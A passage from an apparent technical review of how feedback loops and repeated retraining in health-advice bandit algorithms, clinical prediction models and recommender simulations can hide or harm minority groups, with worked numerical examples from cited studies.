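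*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows that this strategy succeeds in the long run exactly when the true average result of an inferior option, combined with what the designers already know about how rewards work, is enough to reveal that the option is inferior. For example, if they knew that the best prompt always added at least 35 minutes, a steady 30 minutes from the walking prompt would show that another prompt was better. Designers of health apps will seldom have this kind of information.

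A varied stream of users can sometimes do the exploring. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, assume that the reward from option i is Xᵀβᵢ plus noise, where X lists a person's recorded features and βᵢ contains the effect of each feature under that option. If the app currently rates strength higher for older people and walking higher for younger people, it goes on collecting data about both. Bastani and colleagues prove that a greedy algorithm with two options needs no deliberate exploration if, for every vector u,

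the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] is at least λ₀ > 0

The indicator 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} selects the people on one side of a dividing line. So no matter how the current estimates divide users between the two options, the people on each side must still vary in every recorded feature. The algorithm can then learn how each feature changes the effect of each option.

A large and varied majority does not guarantee this. Suppose one feature records wheelchair use, and the estimates steer every wheelchair user away from strength prompts. The app then gets no data on how wheelchair users respond to those prompts, however diverse its other users are. The condition also fails if the model includes a constant term, as the Oralytics toothbrushing model does, because the estimates can then favor one option for everyone. If a group responds differently for a reason the app does not record, variety in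 the recorded features will not reveal the difference.

A greedy algorithm may still find the best policy by luck when the condition does not hold. Bastani and colleagues also designed a version that starts greedy and explores only after a statistical test indicates that learning has stalled. They cite a comparison on 524 datasets in which the greedy approach beat a wide range of other algorithms on more than 400. This is a good reason not to assume that greedy systems usually fail. However, the comparison measured total performance, which bad results for a small group barely affect.

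Exploration does not always protect a minority either. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) compares how much reward a minority loses when an algorithm learns from everyone and when it learns from the minority alone. In a constructed example motivated by driving directions, a standard exploring algorithm did worse for the minority when the majority was present. The minority's total loss after T users grew at least in proportion to √T, whereas without the majority it stayed below a fixed limit. A slight change to the example reversed the result, and no algorithm can achieve the better outcome in both cases.

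If the minority is a constant fraction of users and the total loss grows like √T, the loss per person still shrinks. In this example, the majority delays good advice but does not prevent it forever. Raghavan and colleagues also showed that when users' features vary enough, a greedy algorithm almost eliminates the majority's harmful effect.

### How an average can hide a minority

Many health apps, like Oralytics, combine a person's own data with other people's. If a hypothetical walking prompt adds 500 steps each for 90 users and reduces the other 10 users' counts by 200 steps each, its average effect is (90 × 500 − 10 × 200)/100, or +430 steps.

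A new user from the minority now joins. After n observations of this person, the app gives their own data a weight of n/(n + 30) and the average the remaining weight. If the person's own results average exactly −200, the estimate is

(30 × 430 − 200n) / (n + 30)

After 30 observations the estimate is still +115 steps, and it doesn't turn negative until the 65th. By then, a person using a greedy app that sends one prompt a day would have walked 13,000 fewer steps than without the prompts.

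If half the minority quits and the app averages only its remaining users, the average rises to about +463 and the wait increases to 70 observations. Even if all ten leave, the average cannot exceed +500, and the estimate turns negative at the 76th observation. With a fixed weight, the feedback loop therefore soon levels off. Most of the delay comes from pooling and exists before anyone quits.

Some algorithms adjust how much they pool. The one that Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe in *reBandit* sends messages to young adults who want help cutting down on cannabis. It models each person's response as

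θᵢ = θ_pop + uᵢ

where θ_pop is the part that everyone shares and uᵢ is the individual's difference from it. The algorithm estimates from the data how much people differ. If they seem alike, it relies more on the shared part.

This adjustment can remove the plateau. In the simplest version of such a model, the 30 in the walking example is the noise variance divided by the variance between people. When minority users leave, the remaining users look more alike, so this ratio rises. The last column below recalculates the ratio from the remaining users, with the noise unchanged.

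| Minority users remaining | Average effect | Wait with the ratio fixed at 30 | Wait with the ratio recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +430 steps | 65 observations | 65 observations |
| 5 | +463 steps | 70 observations | 126 observations |
| 1 | +492 steps | 74 observations | 612 observations |
| 0 | +500 steps | 76 observations | Never |

The last column is a worst case because it assumes that the app discards the data of everyone who leaves. The algorithm in *reBandit* keeps former participants in its model, so their data still count, though they contribute fewer observations. It also keeps the probability of sending a message between 0.2 and 0.8, so it continues to test both sending and not sending, but it sometimes sends messages that it has learned are unhelpful.

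*It felt more real* (2025) describes MiWaves, a pilot that used this algorithm with real participants. The plan allowed each person 60 decisions over 30 days, so a wait of 65 observations would outlast the study.

In simulations by Ghosh and colleagues, adaptive pooling did as well as full pooling or slightly better. In one setting, its average total reward for engagement was 128.5 per user, compared with 127.8 for full pooling. When they simulated stronger effects, they made the messages beneficial or neutral for everyone, which ruled out a minority like the ten walkers. *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger gain for another method that adjusts each person's degree of personalisation. The method's regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option, was on average 26 percent lower than that of the best existing methods. This average does not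 show whether people with unusual responses also benefited.

In the walking example, the full pooling that Oralytics uses would give a person's own data no special weight, so the app would never learn to stop prompting the minority unless some recorded feature distinguished them. Trella and colleagues tested their choice of full pooling by rerunning the trial 500 times in a simulation built from its data. The average brushing score was 69.7 with full pooling and 69.4 with separate learning. The 25th-percentile scores were almost identical, at 43.05 and 43.02. Pooling therefore did not seem to hurt people who brushed poorly, but they are not necessarily the people for whom prompts backfire.

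The second version of the activity app HeartSteps, described by Liao and colleagues, instead learned about each person separately. It started with estimates from an earlier study of 37 healthy, sedentary adults, although its new users had mildly raised blood pressure. Like the +430 in the walking example, those estimates can lead to bad advice for an unusual user. But they do not change when other users quit, so the departures cannot make the advice worse during the trial.

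Dropout in one trial could affect the next if the next trial takes its starting estimates from the people who stayed. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a forthcoming HeartSteps trial that takes its starting estimates from a study of cardiac rehabilitation patients. In that study, the app sent activity suggestions at random with a probability of 0.5, so no earlier algorithm could have skewed which suggestions people received. However, patients who stopped using the app would still have contributed less data.

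## Theory: when predictions change the outcomes that are recorded

In the urn model, police visits changed which crimes entered the records, but not how many crimes took place. Health software can change the outcome itself. If an app predicts that someone will skip a workout and therefore stops suggesting one, the person becomes more likely to skip it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analyse what happens when developers keep retraining a model on outcomes that its own predictions have influenced.

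### When repeated retraining settles

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on that model. Each retraining finds the model that best fits the data its predecessor produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here Z is one person's record, ℓ is the model's error on it, and E is the average. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

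ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes slightly, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how quickly that function's slope changes as the model or the data change. Convergence is guaranteed when ε is less than γ/β, which roughly means that people's reactions to a new model must be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best fit. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, at most a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten rounds. If ε reaches γ/β, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and the researchers constructed cases in which retraining never settles.

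One of their examples, a biased coin, can be adapted to exercise advice. Suppose that 70 percent of regulars and 30 percent of beginners exercise in a given week, and that predictions are partly self-fulfilling. For every 10 points that a prediction lies above or below 50 percent, the true rate moves 2 points in the same direction from its original value. The first model predicts 70 and 30 percent, which moves the true rates to 74 and 26. The next model predicts 74 and 26, which moves them to 74.8 and 25.2. With further retraining, the rates settle at 75 and 25. The feedback loop amplifies the bias by widening the gap between the groups from 40 points to 50, but no further.

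### Why a stable model need not be a good one

Stability means only that a model fits the data it helped to produce. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because developers never see data that would give them a reason to change the model. A different model might have produced different data and fitted that data better than the stable model fits its own.

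Perdomo and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest error on the data that results from its own use. They proved that stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have little effect on the data. "Optimal" refers to prediction error, not health. In the exercise example, the optimal model predicts 83 percent for regulars and 17 percent for beginners, and the true rates become 77 and 23 percent. Its predictions are nearly 7 points off, but its average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188) because its predictions discourage beginners even more, and more extreme behavior is easier to predict.

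When predictions affect outcomes more strongly, a stable model can have the highest prediction error of any available model. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller and colleagues (2021) constructed a case in which, for any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining reliably converges to the model with the highest error on the data its own predictions produce.

The convergence condition also excludes many health systems, because it assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. An alert threshold breaks this assumption, since a patient whose sepsis score rises from 24 to 25 may get a doctor's attention as a result. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, dropped the assumption and proved that developers can still find calibrated predictions efficiently. The result holds if the model may randomise and its predictions change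 only outcomes, not the recorded features. For yes-or-no outcomes, these predictions are also stable.

Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In Perdomo's counterexample, the chance of the outcome is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50 percent, and one point below it for higher forecasts. A model that switches at random between 50 percent and just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error of 0.25 is the highest possible here. Always forecasting 0 percent and always forecasting 100 percent both give an error of 0.01. If the outcome were a heart attack, the first would lead to heart attacks in 1 percent of people and the second in 99 percent.

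### Strong feedback and uneven feedback

The early results apply mainly when a model has a weak influence on its data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied strong influence. In the simplest version, the average outcome for a person is

s + b · f

where f is the model's prediction, b is the strength of the feedback, and s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. Ordinary retraining converges only if b lies between −1 and 1. If the developers add a penalty of size δ for large predictions, retraining converges whenever b is smaller in size than 1 + δ, and the predictions settle at

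s / (1 + δ − b)

If b is the same for everyone and the penalty is large enough, the predictions end up proportional to s, so the ranking is right even though the predicted values may be wrong. Hardt gives the example of a website where an item's display position accounts for 90 percent of a click and its quality for 10 percent. Repeated retraining eventually ranks the items by quality. This is a good reason not to assume that strong feedback must entrench the first model's mistakes.

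The argument weakens when feedback differs between groups, as it probably does in health. Suppose strength training would add 10 minutes of activity a week for everyone, so s is 10. A high prediction leads the app to offer more coaching, which is easier to use near a gym, so b is 0.8 for people who live near one and 0.5 for the rest. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 50 minutes for those near a gym and 20 minutes for the rest. With a penalty of δ = 1, they settle at 8.3 and 6.7, while the actual gains are 16.7 and 13.3. The penalty removes most of the gap between the two groups' predictions, but it makes the predictions half the actual gains. An app that ranked people by expected benefit would still put those near a gym first, even though s is the same for everyone.

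Hardt also gives a way to measure the strength of the feedback, b, using three consecutive versions of a model. Without a penalty, b is the second change in the predictions divided by the first. In the exercise example, the predictions for regulars went from 70 to 74 to 74.8, so b is 0.8 divided by 4, or 0.2. A developer who keeps old versions could try this, but the ratio no longer isolates b if conditions change between rounds, for example because exercise habits vary by season or the app's user base changes. The convergence result also requires that no group leave the data altogether.

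The framework of Perdomo and colleagues leaves out the comparison between using a model and using none, which matters more to patients. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the framework always assumes a model is in use, so it cannot define the effect of releasing one.

### How an accurate model can harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison. The paper, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and later in *Patterns*, begins with a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who have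 slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center now withholds it from the patients it would have helped. These patients die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model still appears as accurate as before.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect on AUC. A hospital treats two groups of 100 patients, and with treatment 50 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B survive. A new model predicts these rates correctly. Clinicians then stop treating group A because its predicted survival is low, and its actual survival falls to 20 percent.

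| | Survivors in group A | Survivors in group B | Total deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 50 | 80 | 70 | 0.66 |
| After: only group B treated | 20 | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |

The AUC here compares every survivor with every patient who died, and a tie within a group counts as half a correct ranking. Before the change there are 130 × 70 = 9,100 pairs. The model ranks 4,000 correctly and ties 4,100, so the AUC is (4,000 + 2,050)/9,100, or about 0.66. After the change there are 10,000 pairs, with 6,400 correct and 3,200 tied, so the AUC is 0.80. The AUC has risen even though thirty more people have died, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

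Van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model as harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse than under the old treatment policy. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after release. Their proofs assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into two groups by a single feature, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

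Under these assumptions, the model is always self-fulfilling if clinicians reserve treatment for patients with a good prognosis and the treatment harms neither group. Whether the model is harmful depends on what clinicians did before. If they treated everyone, patients with a poor prognosis lose an effective treatment. If they treated no one, patients with a good prognosis gain the treatment and do better than before. The AUC rises in both cases because the difference in survival between the groups widens.

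The model's accuracy on past data does not affect these results, so a successful validation study does not prevent the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran numerical experiments with treatments that helped on average and found harmful self-fulfilling models even without extreme treatment effects. Some of these models had AUC gains above 0.1.

They also describe how this could perpetuate unequal care. If a group has historically received worse treatment, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for it, and clinicians may then withhold effective treatment because it seems futile. Worse treatment in the past could explain Group A's 50 percent survival. Doctors already limit treatment when the prognosis is poor. For example, they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly.

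A clinician who tries to learn from the predictions can go wrong in a similar way. *2-Step Agent* (2026) describes a rational decision maker who uses a perfectly calibrated prediction to judge whether a treatment works. The decision maker concludes that the treatment helps when they know how much treatment past patients received, but a wrong assumption about past treatment leads them to conclude from the same prediction that it harms, and they switch to the worse option.

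### What calibration reveals after release

Checking calibration would have exposed the change in group A, because the model predicted 50 percent survival and only 20 percent survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved more generally that if a model is calibrated on past data and remains calibrated after release, then for every type of patient either the treatment did not change or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome, so releasing the model did not affect the outcome it predicts.

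So a hospital should expect a useful model to lose calibration, but that loss does not show whether the model helped or harmed patients. If a new treatment had raised group A's survival to 80 percent, the prediction of 50 percent would have been just as far off.

Retraining would also remove the warning. A new version fitted to the latest records would predict 20 percent survival for group A and 80 percent for group B. It would be calibrated, with an AUC of 0.80, and clinicians would continue to withhold treatment from group A. Further retraining would produce the same model, so it is stable in the sense that Perdomo and colleagues use. Even so, 30 more people would die in every cohort than under the original policy. This is consistent with the theorem, because the extra deaths began with the release of the first version and releasing the second changes nothing.

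Real hospitals are more complicated than this, because doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, models use many features, and clinicians override them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work, so a rise in AUC at a real hospital does not prove harm. The closest parallel among wellness apps is one that offers its most intensive coaching only to people predicted to succeed. Its data could show a growing difference in success between those people and other users that this way of allocating coaching had caused, though the stakes would usually be lower.

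### When prevention makes a patient look safe

Reversing the survival example gives a self-defeating prediction. Suppose that without treatment, 20 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B survive. A model identifies group A as high-risk, doctors treat that group, and its survival rate rises to 50 percent. The treatment saves thirty lives but lowers the model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.66. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital might withdraw such a model because its performance appears to have declined.

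If the hospital retrains it instead, the benefit can disappear. Liley and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, studied what they call naive updating, which replaces a risk score with one fitted to data that the old score influenced. They proved that repeated naive updating can make the scores either converge or oscillate between two values.

Scores can converge when higher scores bring more preventive care. For example, a patient may have a 40 percent risk of hospital admission without extra care, and the care may cut that risk by the same percentage as the score. A score of 40 percent then cuts the risk by 40 percent, to 24 percent. The next model gives a score of 24 percent, so the patient gets less care and the risk rises to about 30 percent. The scores settle near 29 percent, which correctly predicts the patient's risk given the care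 that the score prompts. A doctor who reads it as the risk without extra care would underestimate the danger.

The swings occur when care depends on a threshold. Suppose everyone with a score above 20 percent joins a prevention program that cuts a 40 percent risk of hospital admission to 10 percent. The retrained model scores these patients at 10 percent, so they lose their places and their risk returns to 40 percent. The next version scores them at 40 percent, and they rejoin the program. Out of every 100 such patients, 30 more go to hospital under each version that leaves them out. No stable model exists in this example, and because of the threshold, the convergence condition does not apply.

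The program might cut risk only to 30 percent for people who struggle to reach appointments. They would stay above the threshold and keep their places, while the people the program helped most would lose theirs under every second version. Self-defeating predictions can therefore hurt the better-served group, unlike the self-fulfilling predictions in the cancer example, which hurt patients who were already expected to do badly.

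Better modelling does not solve the problem, because Liley and colleagues also showed that a model that fits the data more closely can perform worse under naive updating. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) reports that stronger interventions increase the bias. It develops one of the remedies that Liley and colleagues proposed, in which developers train the new model on a group of people for whom clinicians had no score. Developers have to set this group aside deliberately. They can't use people who received a score but no treatment instead, because the score may have influenced the decision not to treat them. Simulations on real patient records can estimate how much naive retraining reduces accuracy in practice.

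### When a model learns from its own labels

A feedback loop can distort the records even if predictions have no effect on anyone's health. Software that suggests diagnosis codes, for instance, may produce some of the labels used to train its successor. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies this kind of loop. In each round, the training data grow by m examples labeled by humans and k examples labeled by the current model, and developers train a new model on all the data collected so far.

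The key quantity is δ, the most by which training can increase a bias beyond its level in the training data. Suppose the model's bias eventually levels off at B, measured as the difference from the human labels. The human labels in new data add no bias and the model's labels carry B, so the combined data have a bias of kB/(m + k). Training adds at most δ. At the limit, B = kB/(m + k) + δ, which gives

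B = δ · (m + k) / m

Taori and Hashimoto proved that the bias never exceeds this limit after any number of retraining rounds, as long as δ does not grow with the dataset. If δ is 2 percentage points and humans label half of the new data, the bias cannot exceed 4 points. If they label a fifth, the limit is 10 points, and if they label none, there is no limit.

Taori and Hashimoto call a small δ consistent calibration, which differs from calibration in the clinical sense. If 300 patients have the same vague symptoms and identical records, and 100 of them have thyroid disease, a model that gives each patient a one-third chance of thyroid disease is perfectly calibrated clinically. But if the software records only the most likely diagnosis, it records no thyroid disease, and the next model learns that the condition is rarer than it is. Drawing each diagnosis at random, with a one-third chance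 of thyroid disease, would keep the total near 100 and δ near zero, but it would give many patients the wrong diagnosis. Storing the probability instead of a single diagnosis might avoid both problems, if the next model can learn from probabilities.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on images and text. In one image collection, half the pictures showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80 percent of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Overall accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the increasing skew.

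Gender labels were much less stable. For activities such as cooking, where about 70 percent of the people in the data were labelled female, the first model labelled 90 percent as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 percent when most of the labels came from the model and 95 percent when half did. Most of the error came from the first round of training, before any feedback, and feedback added 5 to 7 points. For activities with mostly male labels, the skew toward male labels grew.

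In the text experiment, the researchers used GPT-2, an early language model, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. When the software sampled words at random according to their probabilities, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 quotation marks per text over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the predicted limit. This result is consistent with the theorem, because the researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone and the true value can be higher. A developer therefore cannot rely on a limit calculated this way.

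Hardt's more recent analysis explains why fresh human data are so effective. If training reproduced its data exactly (δ = 0) and 80 percent of each new training set came from the latest model, the error would shrink by a fifth each round, and about 11 percent of the initial error would remain after ten rounds. Recovery is much slower if developers also keep all the old data. With the same mix of additions, a tenfold increase in the number of rounds would remove only about 37 percent of the remaining error.

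Both analyses assume that the human labels are correct, but medical labels are often wrong. If doctors miss many cases of diabetes, a steady supply of new records will move the model's predictions towards the rate of diagnosis rather than the true rate of the disease.

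## Simulations of recommender systems over repeated retraining

Proofs about feedback loops need simple assumptions. A simulation can use real records and ordinary recommender software instead, with a rule standing in for the users. Most of these studies concern films, music or shopping, and follow roughly the same cycle:

1. Train a recommender on records of what people chose or rated.
2. Produce a ranked list of recommendations for each user.
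3. Apply a rule to decide which item each simulated user accepts.
4. Add that choice to the user's record as if it were real.
5. Retrain on the enlarged data and repeat.

Simulation lets researchers test several recommenders on the same users, which is hard to do with real people. The weak point is step 3, because its rule for which recommendations users accept isn't based on observations of these users accepting any. *EchoTrace* (2026), which simulates recommenders built on language models, relies less on such a rule because only a set fraction of the new data comes from recommendations. The rest comes from what each user actually did in that period.

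### Profiles that drift towards the majority

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, ran the cycle for 20 rounds on MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million ratings of 3,706 films. They compared three recommenders. MostPopular offers everyone the most popular films they have not yet seen. UserKNN recommends films using the ratings of the 50 most similar users. BPR learns a numerical description of each user and film, and uses these to rank the films. A simulated user accepted the film in position n of the list with a probability that depended on

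e^(αn)

where α is negative, so films near the top had the best chance. The user's own taste played no part in this choice.

Under all three recommenders, the recommended films became more popular on average from round to round. The researchers also described each person's profile by the share of ratings in each of 18 genres, and measured its drift as

Σ p · log(p/q)

where p is a genre's original share, q is its later share, and the sum runs over all genres. The result is zero if nothing has changed. Profiles drifted further over time, and women's drifted more than men's. Women's profiles moved towards the original average for all users, while men's moved slightly away from it. Mansoury and colleagues attribute this to the men's larger share of the ratings, which tilted the recommendations towards films that men had rated.

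This is direct evidence of a feedback loop affecting a minority more than the majority, but only in simulation. The results appear as graphs without effect sizes or statistical tests. Women also had shorter profiles. The last two rows below are calculated from the published totals, and the final row assumes that each user accepts one film per round.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 4,331 | 1,709 |
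| Ratings | 753,769 | 246,440 |
| Ratings per person | 174 | 144 |
| Share of the final profile made up of simulated choices | 10.3% | 12.2% |

For small changes, the drift measure grows with the square of that share. Shorter profiles alone could therefore make women's drift about 40 percent larger than men's, even if the recommendations suited both groups equally well. Profile length does not explain why women's profiles moved towards the overall average, so the majority's influence probably accounts for some of the effect.

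The formula for simulated ratings is also odd as printed. It multiplies the film's average rating by the spread of the user's ratings, then adds the user's average rating and noise. A film average of 3.5, a spread of 1 and a user average of 3.6 give 7.1 before noise, which the formula cuts to the maximum of 5. Unless the researchers first centred the film averages, nearly every accepted film would get the maximum rating. This would mainly affect UserKNN, which learns from the rating values.

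Mansoury and colleagues stress that the drift is in the recorded profiles, not in users' real tastes, but the next model learns from those profiles. In a later thesis, *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), Mansoury acknowledges that real users sometimes prefer a film lower on the list.

### When similar users become too similar

An earlier simulation used invented people instead of real ratings. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, created 100 users with fixed preferences and added ten new items at each step. Each user chose the item with the highest value of

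n^(−0.8) · P

where n is the item's position in the list and P is the part of its benefit that the user could foresee. On average, users could foresee 98 percent of the benefit.

The researchers paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender, and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. For example, two people who have each tried ten exercises, five of them the same, have a score of 5/15, or 0.33. They then compared this score with the same pair's score under an ideal recommender based on everyone's true preferences.

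When the recommenders trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When the recommenders retrained at every step, the excess similarity kept growing under all of them except one that ranked items at random, and users gained no corresponding benefit. The users who benefited least tended to be the most homogenised. This fits the idea that feedback loops harm people with unusual needs, but a correlation among simulated users does not prove that homogenisation caused them to benefit less.

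In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description, ran 400 trials per recommender and got a similar pattern. However, members of the same team showed that the result depends on how users are paired. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) paired users by their true preferences instead of the recommender's current estimate of them. Two of the recommenders then made users less alike than the ideal one did. The change affected one line of code out of hundreds.

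Both definitions are reasonable, but the original one pairs users who are likely to get the same recommendations, so it partly builds in the overlap. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids this problem. Every recommender except the random one still made the paired users more alike than the ideal one did. The finding that retraining makes a whole population more uniform is therefore more robust than the finding about similar users.

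The real data used in other simulations may not be a clean starting point either. Chaney and colleagues point out that MovieLens ratings already reflect an earlier recommender's influence, because the MovieLens website recommends films to its members.

### Does a recommender narrow what people choose?

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reported that the feedback loop broadens what each person buys while concentrating total demand on fewer products. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, tested for this pattern using purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music service. They ran eight recommenders for 24 simulated months, retraining them monthly. At each choice, a user followed the recommender with a fixed probability of 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent. Otherwise,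 the user chose from candidates that were 40 percent generally popular items, 40 percent personal favorites and 20 percent items new to that user.

The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone uses all their items equally often and approaches 1 as their use concentrates on a few. A person who does four exercises five times each scores 0, while someone who does one of them 17 times and the other three once each scores 0.6.

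At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations spread their listening more evenly. The effect on individual Amazon customers was small and varied by recommender, but their combined purchases generally became more concentrated. With the SpectralCF recommender, the Gini coefficient for total demand was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everyone always did. Raising the probability of following them from 20 to 80 percent increased coffee purchases by 36 percent and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86 percent.

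However, individual diversity fell month by month at every level of reliance on the recommender, including zero. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent broadening is illusory. That goes too far, because the recommender cannot have caused the fall when nobody followed it. A more likely cause is the rule for unaided choices, which keeps returning people to popular and familiar items. As a person's history grows, their favorites also build up a longer lead over other items, which raises the Gini coefficient.

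Comparing different levels of reliance at the same date better isolates the recommender's effect, and on Last.fm that comparison favors the recommender. But more even listening is not necessarily more varied, because the measure covers only items a person has used. Someone who did a single exercise 20 times would also score 0. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the gain under SpectralCF on Last.fm to users spreading their attention differently among items they already knew.

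The Amazon volunteers had also reported their age, race, smoking habits and diabetes status, but the published results are averages over all users, so they do not show whether the loop affected some groups, such as people with diabetes, differently.

### Do corrections last?

A correction that works on today's data could fail after several rounds of retraining. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) tested two corrections over 50 rounds on four datasets of films, music and product reviews. Both reorder a finished list of recommendations. One, xQuAD, moves less popular items up, and the other, Calibration, matches the mix of popular and unpopular items to the user's history. In each round, each simulated user picked one of 30 recommended items at random.

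Popularity counts rise in any such simulation because every round adds ratings, so the researchers calculated how fast they would rise under random recommendations. In the Epinions product-review dataset, 8,485 users each add one rating per round to a catalog of 8,462 items, which raises the average count by about one. The recommended items' popularity rose markedly faster than that, which is better evidence of amplification than a rise alone.

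On the larger MovieLens dataset, both corrections kept reducing popularity bias throughout the simulation, but only when the researchers gave them a high weight relative to accuracy. On Epinions, which has records for a much smaller share of possible user-item pairs, the corrections sometimes had little effect. Health apps often have sparse data too, especially about small groups, so the Epinions result may be more relevant to them.

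"Fairness" in this study means that the recommender finds relevant unpopular items as reliably as relevant popular ones. Holzleitner and colleagues leave comparisons between groups of people to future work. They cite a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues that did compare groups, using software that suggests professional contacts. In that simulation, corrections improved fairness overall, but minority groups remained at a disadvantage in the long run.

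Few researchers test bias corrections over repeated rounds. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 that did so, either in simulations or with live users. Of these, 13 measured only performance, such as click rates or accuracy, four measured only fairness, and seven measured both. A correction can therefore count as a success because click rates didn't fall, even if no one checked whether it removed the bias.

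Of the 24 studies Stoecker and colleagues reviewed, 22 concerned recommenders, and none of those 22 concerned health recommenders. They searched computing databases and preprints but no medical databases, so they could have missed studies of health recommenders. They also note that the field has no widely used simulator, which makes results hard to compare.

### Sending in users with no tastes

In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) ask how to tell whether a food recommender causes unhealthy eating or merely reflects its users' tastes. Records of real meals cannot easily answer this because they mix the two influences. They therefore simulate users who have no preferences and choose at random from what the system offers. If the choices still shift in one direction, user preferences cannot be the cause.

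They tried this on film data and on a large commercial recommender, with popularity in place of nutrition. In the commercial system, each test user began with a random item, which on average was more popular than about half the catalog. This average jumped by 33.5 percentage points after a single recommendation, then stayed roughly level. After 50 steps, the chosen items were on average more popular than 83 percent of the catalog. Users varied widely, and popularity trended upwards for 41 percent of them after the first jump. In the film data, popularity also jumped at first but then declined for almost everyone.

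The decline does not contradict the growing popularity bias that Mansoury and colleagues found in the same film data, because Yao and colleagues updated only the user profiles during a run and never retrained the model. Their test therefore measures a recommender's built-in bias, but not whether retraining strengthens it.

The method would suit health advice. A developer could give every dish a nutrition score and simulate diners who choose at random. If their meals became steadily less healthy, the system would be the cause. The developer could then add diners who prefer sweet food, and compare what they eat when the system picks the menu with what they eat from random menus. Yao and colleagues also recommend looking beyond the average, because it matters if a system encourages even a few people to replace meals with dessert.

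### What carries over to health advice

Simulations of repeated retraining on food, exercise or wellbeing data are rare, and none appears to have compared its effects on different groups of users. The review *Food Recommender Systems* (2017) noted that researchers mostly evaluated food recommenders with methods borrowed from film and music recommendation. Trella et al. and Ghosh et al. simulated health apps, but mainly to decide how much data to pool across users.

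Vandeputte's *The Coaching Scenario* models dietary advice as a repeated interaction between a person and a recommender. The recommender suggests a change to each food choice, and the person's preferences can shift in response. According to Holzleitner and colleagues, strategies that accounted for choices beyond the next one were better at changing behavior. Vandeputte's thesis, *Les systèmes de coaching*, also treats a change in habits as the goal of recommendation. This work studies how to improve a diet and does not examine what happens when the recommender's training data leave people out.

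The measures used in studies of film recommenders transfer poorly to health. A rise in the average popularity of recommended items counts as bias in those studies, but in health it may show that the system is learning. If brisk walking helps most people, a good system should recommend it often. The harm comes from recommending it to people it does not suit, which neither average popularity nor catalog diversity can detect.

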